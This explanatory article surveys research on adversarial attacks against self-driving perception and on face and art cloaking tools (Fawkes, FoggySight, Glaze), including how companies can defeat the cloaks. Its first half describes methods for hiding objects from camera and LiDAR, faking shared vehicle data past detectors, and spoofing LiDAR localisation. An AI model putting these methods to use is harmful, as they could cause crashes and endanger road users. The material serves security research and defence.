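Many self-driving systems combine a camera with LiDAR so that one can correct the other. A sticker changes the camera image but barely affects the LiDAR. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for a single change that would mislead both sensors. They chose to change an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud.

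The researchers started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and ran a search that moved each point of its surface by up to 2 centimetres along each axis. The attack was white-box and needed gradients, which Apollo's grid of cells made hard to compute. The number of laser points in a cell changes only when a point crosses the cell's border, and then it jumps by one, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. The researchers replaced the jump with a smooth approximation.

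The main attack counted as a success only if the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their outputs could recover it.

| Test | Object | Result with the ordinary object | Result with the altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-rendered objects in recorded street scenes | Traffic cone, bench and toy car | Detected in every scene | Missed in 91% to 100% of scenes |
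| Real LiDAR on a real vehicle, no camera | 75-centimetre cube | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Real camera and LiDAR on a miniature road | Small traffic cone | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Traffic cone | No crashes in 100 runs | 100 crashes in 100 runs |

The often-quoted success rate of at least 91% comes from the rendered objects alone. Random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the calculated shape mattered. The physical evidence is weaker, partly because the cube only had to fool an older version of Apollo's LiDAR network. The miniature test used both sensors, but its distances correspond to only 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road. A car at 25 miles per hour needs about 7 metres to brake, so it would have to detect the cone from farther away than that.

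Nobody drove a real self-driving car towards one of these objects. The team also did not test systems in which a single network combines data from both sensors, or systems with radar, which might make the attack harder. Among the defences they tried, smoothing the sensor data worked best without harming ordinary detection, but the altered cone still went undetected in 66% of scenes.

### Data from other cars

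Cars can also share sensor data by radio, which lets each car detect objects hidden from its own sensors. But an attacker who controls one of the cars can send false data. Cryptographic signatures do not prevent this, because the attacker's car is a legitimate member of the group.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, a mainly Michigan team, found that the attacker's options depend on what the cars share:

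- **Raw LiDAR points.** The attacker calculates where the car's laser beams would have hit an imaginary object and replaces the real points with those.
- **Feature maps.** These are the lists of numbers that a detector computes partway through its work. The attacker uses gradients to alter them, with one step for each LiDAR scan.
- **Finished detections.** The attacker can simply report a car that does not exist. Removing a real one almost never worked (0.3% of cases), because the other cars still reported it.

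In simulated traffic, the attacks on raw points and feature maps succeeded in 86% to 99% of cases. The measure was generous for fake cars, because any overlap between the detected box and the intended position counted as a success. The team also used recordings from three real cars at Mcity, Michigan's test track. In one recording, a fake vehicle appeared in 76% of frames during a five-second turn, and Apollo stopped for it.

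CARLO gave little protection against false LiDAR points, doing little better than guessing once the attacker made sure that no laser beam seemed to pass through the fake object. The researchers therefore built CAD, a detector in which each car shares a map of the areas it sees as free, occupied or hidden. CAD raises an alarm if the combined system reports a car where an honest vehicle sees empty road, or if it misses something that a vehicle sees on the road.

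According to the abstract, CAD detects 91.5% of attacks, with false alarms in 3% of cases. The detection rate is lower in the detailed results, at 81% to 84% for the attacks on raw points and feature maps. CAD can catch an attack only if at least one honest car can see the affected spot. Its false-alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles.

Qingzhao Zhang, who led this work at Michigan and is now at the University of Arizona, later developed an attack that evades CAD with two Michigan colleagues. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes how to shift a real car's apparent position slightly instead of inventing or deleting a car. Even unaltered maps never agree perfectly, so CAD has to ignore conflicts smaller than a threshold of about 2.7 square metres. If a car 4.5 metres long appears half a metre to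 one side of its true position, the conflict covers only 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 square metres.

Half a metre matters because the driving software predicts where other cars are going. If a neighbouring car seems to drift sideways over several frames, the software may predict that it will cut in. In a simulator, this caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads. Making a stopped car appear to be outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. The attack worked less well on recorded traffic, particularly from real roads, where it brought the other car's predicted path within 3 metres of the victim in only 7% to 11% of cases, compared with up to 50% in simulated recordings.

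CAD caught at most 13% of these attacks when the researchers allowed false alarms in 5% of cases. Their new detector, PoseGuard, caught 58% to 84% in simulated data and about half in real-world data. The attack changes a tiny part of a feature map, so comparing whole maps averages the change away. PoseGuard compares only the parts around objects that could affect the car's driving.

However, PoseGuard mainly detects false features that have been amplified. In the simulated tests, the attacker usually multiplies these features by two or three to outvote the honest cars. In single-frame tests, an attacker who skipped this step still moved the car roughly to the intended position in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of these attacks.

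### LiDARs that are harder to imitate

Newer LiDARs that vary the timing of their pulses make it hard for an attacker to place false points precisely. Guesmi and Shafique also list fingerprinting, in which the sensor gives its pulses a recognisable pattern and can reject echoes that lack it.

Randomised timing offers much less protection against an attacker who only wants to destroy data. The attacker can fire laser pulses in rapid succession without predicting the sensor's timing, because some will arrive while the sensor is detecting light. According to Nagata and colleagues, such an attack can remove almost all points across 80 degrees, even on recent LiDARs. They consider fingerprinting promising against both kinds of attack.

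Lost points can also confuse a car about its own position, which it often finds by matching its LiDAR scan to a map or to earlier scans. A long, blank wall tells the car how far away the wall is but not how far along it the car has driven. A lamp post can supply that. The 2025 study scores how much each point $p$ matters:

$$I_p=|u\cdot v_p|$$

Here $u$ is the direction in which the whole scan fixes the car's position least firmly, and $v_p$ is the direction in which the point fixes it most firmly. Both have length one, so the score is near 1 for the lamp post and near 0 for the wall. The attack works best where the high-scoring points are close enough together for one laser to reach them.

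In an outdoor test, a small vehicle's estimate of its position was wrong by 2.8 to 8.4 metres, depending on the attack and the software. On a local road, an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to bring a car to the lane line. But the vehicle located itself by LiDAR alone, using an older sensor that the researchers had limited to a range of 50 metres. As a remedy, they suggested motion sensors, which measure acceleration and turning.

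Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* that adding motion sensors is not always enough. They injected a false wall that moved back and forth slowly enough that the software did not discard it as an error. In a real-world test with many landmarks, the false wall disrupted a program that already combined LiDAR with motion sensors, while two older attacks had no effect on it.

Nagata and colleagues propose keeping the LiDAR and motion-sensor data separate and comparing the movement that each indicates. If the two differ too much, the vehicle navigates by the motion sensors until the attack ends, then restarts the LiDAR matching. They report that this defence detects false positions with more than 90% accuracy. Small errors in motion sensing add up, so the defence suits short attacks better than long ones. An earlier method, DefenSLAM, removes the false points and keeps the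 rest of the scan, but it needs the LiDAR's raw signal, which most commercial sensors do not provide.

### Attacks outside research

None of these studies cites a case of someone using such an attack on a car outside research, even though driverless taxis with LiDAR already carry passengers on public roads. This is some evidence that the attacks are difficult or not worth the trouble. Standing in front of a driverless taxi is an easier way to stop it.

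The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attack has ever happened. A laser pulse leaves no mark on the car, and driving systems sometimes brake for no reason even when nobody is attacking them. To tell an attack from an ordinary error, the operator would have to keep the raw sensor data and look for signs of tampering. The lack of known attacks on shared data means even less, because companies have mostly tried the technology in road trials, so attackers have had few cars to target.

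## How does Fawkes hide a face from recognition systems, and does the protection last?

Fawkes, a tool that Shan and colleagues at Chicago released in 2020, misleads models to protect people, unlike the attacks on cars and sensors, which put people in danger. It alters the photographs that companies use to build face recognisers.

### Building a recogniser from scraped photographs

By 2020 the company Clearview AI had scraped more than three billion images from social media and other public sources without asking the people in them. Police forces used its system. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*, a survey from the same Chicago lab, divide the making and use of such a system into five stages:

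1. **Collection.** The operator scrapes photos or takes them with its own cameras.
2. **Preparation.** Software finds each face, crops it and standardises it.
3. **Feature extractor.** The operator trains a network to convert a face into a position in feature space, so that photos of one person lie close together. This takes millions of labelled faces, so many operators license a finished network.
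4. **Reference database.** The operator runs photos of known people through the extractor and stores the positions with their names.
5. **Matching.** The system converts a new photo in the same way and looks for the closest stored position.

Fawkes corrupts the reference database. The feature extractor still works normally, but the company stores a false position for anyone who cloaked their photos before posting them. An uncloaked photo taken later, perhaps by a shop's camera, lies far from that position, so it doesn't match.

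Fawkes only works on photos that people can alter before a company gets them. UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* reports that Fawkes has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those used by law enforcement. Police have also searched Clearview's scraped photos, however, so they don't rely only on legitimately obtained images.

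### How Fawkes calculates a cloak

Fawkes first chooses a target, another person whose photos lie far from the user's in feature space. It then moves the features of the user's photo $x$ towards those of the target's photo $x_T$, as in the formula from the first section. In practice, the search turns the limit on visible change into a penalty:

$$\min_d \; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+d)\big)+\lambda\max\big(|d|-\rho,\,0\big)$$

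Here $|d|$ is a score for how different the two pictures look to a person, based on their visual structure instead of a sum of pixel differences. Shan and colleagues set the limit $\rho$ at 0.007. A change that scores 0.005 adds no penalty, while one that scores 0.010 adds a penalty of 0.003 times the weight $\lambda$.

Suppose feature space has only two dimensions, and a matcher picks the nearest stored photo but rejects anything more than 2 units away. Ana has posted two ordinary photos, which the extractor places at (1, 2) and (2, 1). Ben has posted one, at (5, 2). A street camera photographs Ana, and the extractor places that picture at (2, 2). Ana's stored photos are each 1 unit away and Ben's is 3, so the system correctly identifies Ana.

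Now suppose Ana had cloaked both photos with a target near (8, 8), and the extractor had placed them at (7, 8) and (8, 7). The street photo is still at (2, 2), because Ana did nothing to it. The distance to each of Ana's stored photos is now

$$\sqrt{5^2+6^2}\approx 7.8$$

Ben's photo is the nearest, but it is farther away than the limit of 2, so the system finds no match. Without a limit, the system would name Ben.

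Ana doesn't know which extractor the company uses, so Fawkes calculates the cloak on its own extractor and relies on the cloak also working on the company's. Shan and colleagues found that cloaks transferred better when calculated on an adversarially trained extractor.

### The tests of 2020

Shan and colleagues reported that cloaks protected people at least 95% of the time, regardless of how a company trained its recognition model. The success rate was 100% against the recognition services that Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ offered in 2020. Protection fell but stayed above 80% when the company also had uncloaked photos of the person.

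These rates depend on how the system matches faces. According to Wenger and colleagues, Fawkes was designed for systems that train a small classifier on top of the extractor. This classifier learns from all of a person's photos, so many cloaked ones can outweigh a few ordinary ones. A nearest-photo matcher can identify someone from a single ordinary photo. Ana's old picture at (1, 2) is 1 unit from the street photo, so if it is still in the database, adding cloaked photos near (8, 8) won't prevent a match.

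*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of matching, using LowKey, a similar tool from other researchers, and an updated version of Fawkes. The cloaks caused errors in at least 93% of cases when the company trained a simple classifier on a fixed extractor, and in 73% to 77% when it looked for the nearest photo. With nearest-photo matching, a single uncloaked picture was enough to break the protection. Most people who use the internet already have such a picture online, often because somebody else posted it.

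### FoggySight and protection by other people

*FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020), from Washington, proposed a way to help people whose ordinary photos a company already has. Volunteers, called protectors, alter photos of themselves so that an extractor places them close to the person who needs protection. In the example, Ana's old photo stays at (1, 2), but a volunteer named Carla posts a decoy that lands at (2, 2.5). The decoy is only 0.5 units from the street photo, so the system returns Carla's name. With enough decoys from different people, the search returns many names.

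A protector alters a photo $x$ by solving

$$\min_d\;\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sum_j D\big(f_j(T_i(x+d)),\,v\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The point $v$ lies among the protected person's photos, $D$ is distance in feature space, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any one pixel can change. Each $f_j$ is a different extractor, and each $T_i$ randomly crops the photo, changes its brightness or adds noise. As with the printed turtle, averaging over these variations makes the change less dependent on exact conditions. Using several extractors helps it transfer to other extractors.

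The protection depended on the choice of $v$. The protected person was still the closest match 80% to 90% of the time when all the protectors aimed at the same photo of that person, but only about 20% of the time when each aimed at a randomly chosen photo. Aiming at the average position of the person's photos needed the fewest decoys.

These results are for protectors who have the company's extractor, for whom two to four decoys per ordinary photo were enough to help. Evtimov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure service, whose internals they could not see. They got its identification rate below 10%, but only with much stronger alterations and 36 decoys per ordinary photo. At that ratio, somebody with 50 old photos online would need 1,800 decoys. The experiments also covered only 19 people, so the results might differ in a search among millions.

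If one volunteer supplies most of a person's decoys, the system may misidentify that person as the volunteer. Evtimov and colleagues therefore wanted many volunteers to protect each person, with none contributing much more than the rest. Fawkes creates a similar risk for strangers. Wenger and colleagues gave the example of someone who commits a crime while using a protection tool, and police then arrest the stranger whom the system identifies instead. They noted that police often act on partial matches and that recognisers misidentify people of colour more often, and they called for urgent research on the problem.

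### Why the later mover wins

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had a more fundamental objection, which applies even to people who start with no photos online. A user has to choose a cloak before posting a picture, but the company can keep the picture for years and choose its model later. People's faces change slowly, so a picture taken at 20 can still identify somebody at 30.

They described this as a game with many rounds. In each round, users post new photos, with better cloaks if they have them, and the company adds the photos to its collection. Suppose that in 2027 the company finds a model that resists every cloak used up to 2025. It can train on the photos from before 2026 and ignore newer ones, so better cloaks in later rounds don't help. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that there could be no arms race, because a cloak has to beat every future model.

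To test the argument, they used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they cloaked all of one celebrity's training photos and none of the other 529 people's. They then tested whether the system could recognise uncloaked photos of that celebrity. They repeated this with 20 different people and averaged the error rates.

A company can adapt to Fawkes, because anyone can download the tool, cloak photos and train on them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with half of the celebrities, teaching an extractor to give cloaked and ordinary photos of the same person similar positions. Before this training, the extractor failed on 55% to 77% of photos of people who had used cloaks, compared with 8% for other people. Afterwards, it recognised cloak users as reliably as other people, including cloak users whose cloaked photos it had not trained on. The researchers also trained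 a detector on photos of 25 people. It found 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 others, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A company could use it to discard cloaked photos, and police might take an interest in people who used cloaks.

A company that waits may get a face-recognition model that Fawkes can't fool. The original release, version 0.3, seriously harmed only the extractor it used to calculate its cloaks. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its own newer extractor and worked on several older ones. But it failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model from March 2021, and against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the adapted CLIP.

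The results for version 1.0 show that cloaks often fail on unfamiliar models, whether or not those models are newer. They are weaker evidence than they seem about whether waiting for newer models defeats cloaks, because MagFace and CLIP both came out before version 1.0. A separate experiment with images of ordinary objects tests the effect of time better. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues calculated perturbations on four image classifiers from 2015 or earlier, which reduced those classifiers' accuracy from 93% to zero (counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five). On the same perturbed images, a network from December 2015 scored 36% and one from October 2020 scored 86%.

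They also tested whether people who had used the old version of Fawkes could regain protection by switching to the new one. When half of a person's photos had the old cloak and half had the new one, the error rate on version 1.0's own extractor was 6%, compared with 100% when all had the new cloak. The older photos were enough for the extractor to identify the person.

Evtimov and colleagues had expected companies to avoid models trained to resist perturbations, because such models tend to be less accurate on ordinary photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by running the accurate model first and using the resistant one only when the first gave a low-confidence result, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary photos. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

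The experiments favoured the company because the photos came from a tidy collection with correct names and only one person at a time used cloaks. But they also favoured the user by allowing the system only one guess, whereas police looking for a suspect might accept a list of 50 candidates.

Secret random choices for each user might make it harder for a company to train on cloaks, but nobody had designed a tool that used them successfully. They also would not stop a company that waited for a better model. Even a perfect cloak would come too late for many people, because a company could limit itself to photos from before the first cloaking tools appeared. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried most about people who might post photos only because they trusted a cloak. They argued that people needed legislation instead.

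### Chicago's answer

Shan and colleagues wrote in the original paper that they did not believe Fawkes was future-proof, and called it a first step. Zhao was more optimistic in the university's announcement on UChicago CS, the computer science department's news site. He expected "short term countermeasures" but thought tools like Fawkes would keep a significant role in the long run.

The first countermeasure came within months, when the cloaks stopped working against Microsoft's Azure service. The lab then updated Fawkes so that they worked again. UChicago CS's *fawkes tech review* presents this as a cat-and-mouse contest. The update could help with new photos, but it could not change photos people had already posted. By April 2021, Fawkes had been downloaded more than 500,000 times, all before version 1.0 or around its release.

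Wenger defended such tools as something people could use alongside regulation: "Let's give people some power that they didn't have before." This is a reasonable argument for a tool that makes scraping harder or less reliable for a while, but it doesn't address the objection that a person may need protection for decades.

In their survey, Wenger and colleagues largely accepted that objection. They listed "Face images don't change" among the main technical problems, and wrote that a company can try to break a protected photo as often as it likes. One clean reference picture may then be enough to identify the person. Clearview once identified someone who appeared in a picture only as a faint reflection in a mirror.

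They found that no existing tool gave strong protection against recognisers that keep improving, whichever stage it attacked. Only 12 of the 30 tools they counted had been tested against a real recognition product. The tools were also designed for cases where the operator is searching for people in bulk, and somebody determined to find one particular person could hire a private investigator instead.

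In the survey, Wenger and colleagues recommended more work on preventing image collection and on corrupting reference databases. They thought online platforms were better placed than individuals to do both, since a platform can limit scraping and protect pictures of a person that friends have posted. They also suggested seeking methods with provable guarantees, which perturbations lack. Shan and the lab later adapted the cloak to artwork in Glaze, the successor to Fawkes, which also faces the problem of people removing the protection from published images.

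### Cloaks against newer recognisers

Researchers continue to propose ways to protect faces, as in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), and many report success rates above 90%. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found that a common way of testing these tools overstates how well they work.

A real face recognition system finds the face, locates five points such as the eyes, rotates and scales the face to a standard position, and crops it. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how 13 methods were tested, and only the tests of the earliest, from 2021, included all these steps. Most of the others shrank the whole photo or cut out a rough box around the face.

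The difference matters because shrinking a photo samples it at a grid of points, and the effect of a finely patterned perturbation may depend on exactly where those points fall. When Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the grid by half a pixel of the shrunken picture, a basic attack's success rate fell by up to 55.5 percentage points. Cropping away the part of the perturbation outside the face reduced the success rate much less.

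They compared two attacks, with and without proper alignment. The basic one repeats small fast-gradient steps and spreads the change over the whole picture, while the other, their own earlier method, concentrates it on the face. An attack succeeded if the altered photo no longer matched the person's original. As a remedy, they also tried including the alignment step when calculating the perturbation.

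| Attack | Recognisers | Success with the whole photo | Success with an aligned face | Success with an aligned face after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Four standard models from 2016–2019 | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Basic | Three newer models | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Concentrated on the face | Four standard models from 2016–2019 | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Concentrated on the face | Three newer models | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

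Results were similar on commercial services. The basic attack had a 72% success rate in the usual test but only 13% against Face++. In two comparisons, success rates of 100% and 72% in the usual test fell to 18% and 8% against Amazon's Rekognition. The remedy raised success rates on Face++ by 27 and 43 percentage points for the two attacks.

Parlayıcı and colleagues did not retest Fawkes, so their figures don't show how well it would work today but do cast doubt on tests that skip alignment. The remedy is to calculate perturbations through an alignment step, as LowKey did in 2021 before later researchers dropped the practice.

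*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) tested Fawkes at its middle setting. The researchers used an image generator to reconstruct faces from the feature-space positions of cloaked photos. MobileFace, a small recogniser designed for devices such as phones, still often matched the reconstructions to the right person. The cloaked photos therefore kept much of the information that identifies a face, at least for the extractor in that test.

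The 83.9% in the table shows that a well-designed perturbation can fool recognisers it was not calculated on. But none of those recognisers had trained on the altered photos. A company that scraped the photos could train a recogniser on them at any time, or keep them until a better model came out.

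## How does Glaze keep a model from learning an artist's style?

An image generator trained on an artist's pictures can make new ones in the same style. The SAND Lab released Glaze in March 2023 to cloak artwork so that a model trained on it learns a different style.

### How a generator learns to draw

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, the best known of the freely available generators in 2023, is a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise.

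An encoder first compresses each training picture into a shorter list of numbers, which is its position in the model's feature space. The training program then mixes random noise into the list. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, write the mixture as

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the compressed picture, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 1 and 0 that sets how much of the picture is left at step $t$. A neural network receives the mixture, the step and the picture's caption $c$, and guesses the noise. Training reduces the average squared error of the guess:

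$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|_2^2$$

For example, if one number in the list has $z_0=1$, $\varepsilon=-0.5$ and $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, the mixture is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. If the network predicts the noise correctly, subtracting 0.6 × (−0.5) and dividing by 0.8 recovers the original 1. If it predicts zero noise, the same steps give 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and the squared error of the predicted noise is 0.25. The caption makes the noise easier to predict, because knowing that the picture shows a mountain helps the network separate picture from noise.

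To draw a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network removes the noise a little at a time, using the prompt in place of the caption, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

Training such a model from scratch is expensive, at about $600,000 for Stable Diffusion according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). Teaching it one more artist's style takes much less training, because it can already draw mountains, faces and brushstrokes and only has to learn which way of drawing them goes with the artist's name. A person who does this, whom the paper calls a "mimic", collects perhaps 20 of the artist's pictures, adds the artist's name to each caption and trains the model further on them. This further training, called fine-tuning, took 18 minutes on average on an ordinary graphics card. Using it to imitate one artist is called style mimicry.

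A popular shortcut called LoRA leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Januseva and Zarina (2025), in *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, needed about 32 minutes and free online hardware to train one on 20 drawings. Even a single artwork can be enough, according to Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*

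In the first well-known case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away online. A mimic can copy some artists without fine-tuning. Typing the name of the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski into a prompt was enough to imitate his style, because the original training data contained many of his pictures labelled with his name.

### What each side can do

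Glaze's threat model covers a mimic who fine-tunes an image generator on an artist's pictures. As with Fawkes, the protected person acts first. The artist has a laptop and a publicly available encoder, such as Stable Diffusion's. The mimic may be a hobbyist or a company, has a well-trained generator and plenty of computing power, and knows about Glaze, so can adapt the attack to it. The mimic may also have some of the artist's unprotected pictures and mix them with the protected ones.

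### Changing the style and leaving the subject

Shan and colleagues first tried Fawkes, the lab's tool for cloaking faces, on art. They used it with an image generator's encoder to alter each artwork so that its encoding moved towards that of a random picture by another artist. Artists judged this protection successful in only 41% of their ratings.

A generator's encoder keeps far more information than a face recogniser's. It has to preserve the objects, their positions and the colours so that the decoder can rebuild the picture. Fawkes used much of the small visible change it was allowed to shift all of these, although the artist only needs to hide the style. But nobody has a mathematical definition of style, which may lie mostly in colour for an impressionist and in shape for a cubist.

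Glaze gets around this by having a model redraw the artwork. It first chooses a target style, from 1,119 candidates in the 2023 tests. It finds the average position of the artist's pictures in feature space, does the same for each candidate style, and ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist. It then picks one at random from the 280 or so between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A style too close to the artist's would make no visible difference to the imitations. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains that a style too far away would require more conspicuous changes to the artwork. Artists get the best protection if they keep the same target for all their work.

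A style-transfer model then redraws the artwork in the target style, for instance as an oil painting by Van Gogh, with the same subject and layout. The artist never posts this version. Glaze uses it only to calculate the perturbation $d$ for the original artwork $x$:

$$\min_d\;\big\|\Phi(x+d)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(d)-p,\,0\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the encoder and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the artwork redrawn in style $T$. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people, $p$ is the highest LPIPS score allowed without a penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The formula has the same form as the one for Fawkes, with the redrawn artwork in place of a stranger's photograph.

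A feature space with two numbers, the first for subject and the second for style, shows why it helps to move the artwork towards a redrawn copy of itself instead of another artist's picture. The original artwork is at (3, 1) and the redrawn copy is at (3, 7). If the limit on visible change lets Glaze move the artwork by 2 units, it ends up at (3, 3), and all of the change is in style. Another artist's picture might be at (9, 7). Moving the artwork 2 units towards that picture puts it at about (4.4, 2.4), so the style changes by only 1.4. Real feature spaces don't have a separate number for style, and a style-transfer model may also alter the subject a little, in which case Glaze wastes some of the permitted change on copying that alteration.

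Even a partial shift can spoil an imitation. A cloak doesn't change a face recogniser's result unless it pushes the face past a threshold, but a generator's output varies continuously, so even a small shift in what it learns is visible in its images. The result is usually a blend of the original style and the target style. *StyleGuard* (2025), which introduced a competing tool, reports this blend in tests of its own reconstruction of Glaze.

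### How artists judged the imitations in 2023

Shan and colleagues fine-tuned two image generators to imitate the styles of 4 working artists and 195 historical artists. The generators were Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega, which is an open-source model based on OpenAI's first DALL·E. Each working artist supplied 26 to 34 private pictures. The generators had already been trained on work by many of the historical artists, which made those artists' styles harder to protect.

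More than 1,100 people, mostly professional artists, took a first survey, and 151 of them took a longer second one. In each case they looked at four originals and four imitations and rated the protection on a five-point scale, where the top two ratings counted as success. The ratings covered 13 of the 199 artists.

| Test | Ratings that called the protection successful |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, working artists, no Glaze | 4.6% |
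| Stable Diffusion, working artists | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, historical artists | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega, working artists, no Glaze | 31.9% |
| DALL·E-mega, working artists | 97.4% |
| Scenario, a commercial service that imitates styles | At least 92.1% |
| Mimic's encoder differs from the artist's | Over 90.2% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's pictures have a cloak | 87.2% |
| Mimic trains the encoder to ignore cloaks | Over 88.7% |
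| Mimic adds noise or compresses the pictures before training | Over 87.4% |
| Mimic also cleans up the finished imitations | Over 85.3% |

To score Glaze automatically, the researchers had the image model CLIP rank 40 genres for each imitation, and counted a success if the artist's own genre was not among the top three. The artist's genre was outside the top three for about 96% of Stable Diffusion imitations with Glaze and at most 2.4% without it.

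The artists' ratings reflect more than the effect of Glaze. Nearly a third of the raters called the protection successful on DALL·E-mega even when there was none, because the model's pictures were poor. The raters may also have favored the project, since they heard about the survey through other artists and many declined payment. Still, the jump from under 5% to over 90% on Stable Diffusion is much too large for goodwill alone to explain.

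Image quality matters most in the adaptive tests. A model trained on noisy pictures produces noisy pictures, and training the encoder to ignore cloaks also made the imitations worse. Artists reasonably counted a bad copy as a failure for the mimic, but this means Glaze's success in these tests depends on the mimic having no good way to restore the quality. Shan and colleagues tried cleaning up the imitations after the model had produced them, whereas noisy upscaling, the attack that later did the most damage to Glaze, cleans the artist's pictures before training.

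A mimic can also generate many pictures and keep the best. When the researchers generated 100 imitations for a prompt, at least one was in the artist's genre 4.3% of the time. The imitations that matched the genre tended to be of low quality, and raters still judged the protection successful over 94% of the time.

### Old pictures and flat colours

The figure of 87.2% for an artist who can cloak only a quarter of their pictures applies only if the mimic trains on all of them. An artist with 40 pictures online, 10 of them cloaked, has 30 unprotected ones, which is more than a mimic needs. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that somebody could copy an established artist from work collected before Glaze existed.

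If an artist's cloaked and uncloaked pictures are mixed together, a mimic has to tell them apart. In 2023 Shan and colleagues tested a detector that had 20 genuine originals for comparison. It found fewer than 53% of the cloaked pictures, and fewer than 65% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. Detection has since improved. Martin and colleagues examined Glaze's perturbations with a model built to find them, and concluded that the perturbations follow the content of each picture and are consistently detectable.

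Time helps artists more than it helps people who want to hide their faces. Over 81% of the artists surveyed said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less worried about someone copying their old style. More than 40% of those with work online expected the amount to grow by at least a quarter within a year. If they cloaked all the new work, about a fifth of their online pictures would be protected.

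Cloaking takes a lot of computing. In 2023 it took 1.2 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Januseva and Zarina, who had no suitable graphics card, waited two to three hours for each small drawing. The lab offers a web version for artists without a suitable card.

According to the lab's website, The Glaze Project, the marks are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds because there is no texture to hide them. In the 2023 survey, more than 92% of artists were willing to post pictures with an LPIPS limit of 0.05, the setting in the tests above. Almost a third would have accepted 0.2, a level at which the marks are plainly visible. Glaze gives little protection to styles that the generator has already learned, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime.

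An average success rate says little about any one picture. Kang and colleagues applied six other protection methods to 300 artworks and fine-tuned a model on each one. They scored the protection as

$$s=\frac{S_o-S_p}{S_o-S_b}$$

where $S$ is how closely the model's pictures resemble the artist's style after training on the original ($S_o$), after training on the protected version ($S_p$), and with no such training ($S_b$). If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the protection removes 0.3 of the 0.4 that the mimic would have gained, and $s$ is 0.75. Two artworks with similar texture and equally visible perturbations, protected by the same method, scored 0.95 and 0.02. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard with the others, so Glaze probably has the same problem, although it was not one of the six.

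### What the newer versions changed

A bug in Glaze 1.1 left extra marks on pictures until the lab fixed it in February 2024. Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024) lists two improvements in version 2.0, released that April: less noticeable changes to pictures and much better protection against Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, especially for smooth art such as anime and cartoons. Version 2.0 was also about 50% faster on most computers and more than five times as fast on recent Macs, according to CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0*.

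The Glaze Project released version 2.1 in response to noisy upscaling, an attack that became public in June 2024. It confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0. It described the changes in 2.1 as short-term tweaks and said it was planning a stronger update. Version 2.2 does not appear to be that update, since the project announced only that it runs on Windows and supports Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards. The success rates from 2023 are all for the original version.

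Qiu and colleagues tested 24 protections, including Glaze, on faces, objects and art, and measured how far each one pushed the generated pictures away from what the mimic wanted. Against fine-tuning, Glaze came fourth with a score of 139, compared with 22 for random noise and 405 for their own new method. They gave every method the same limit on the change to each pixel, but the released version of Glaze limits visible difference instead, so the ranking may not apply to it.

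### Editing without fine-tuning

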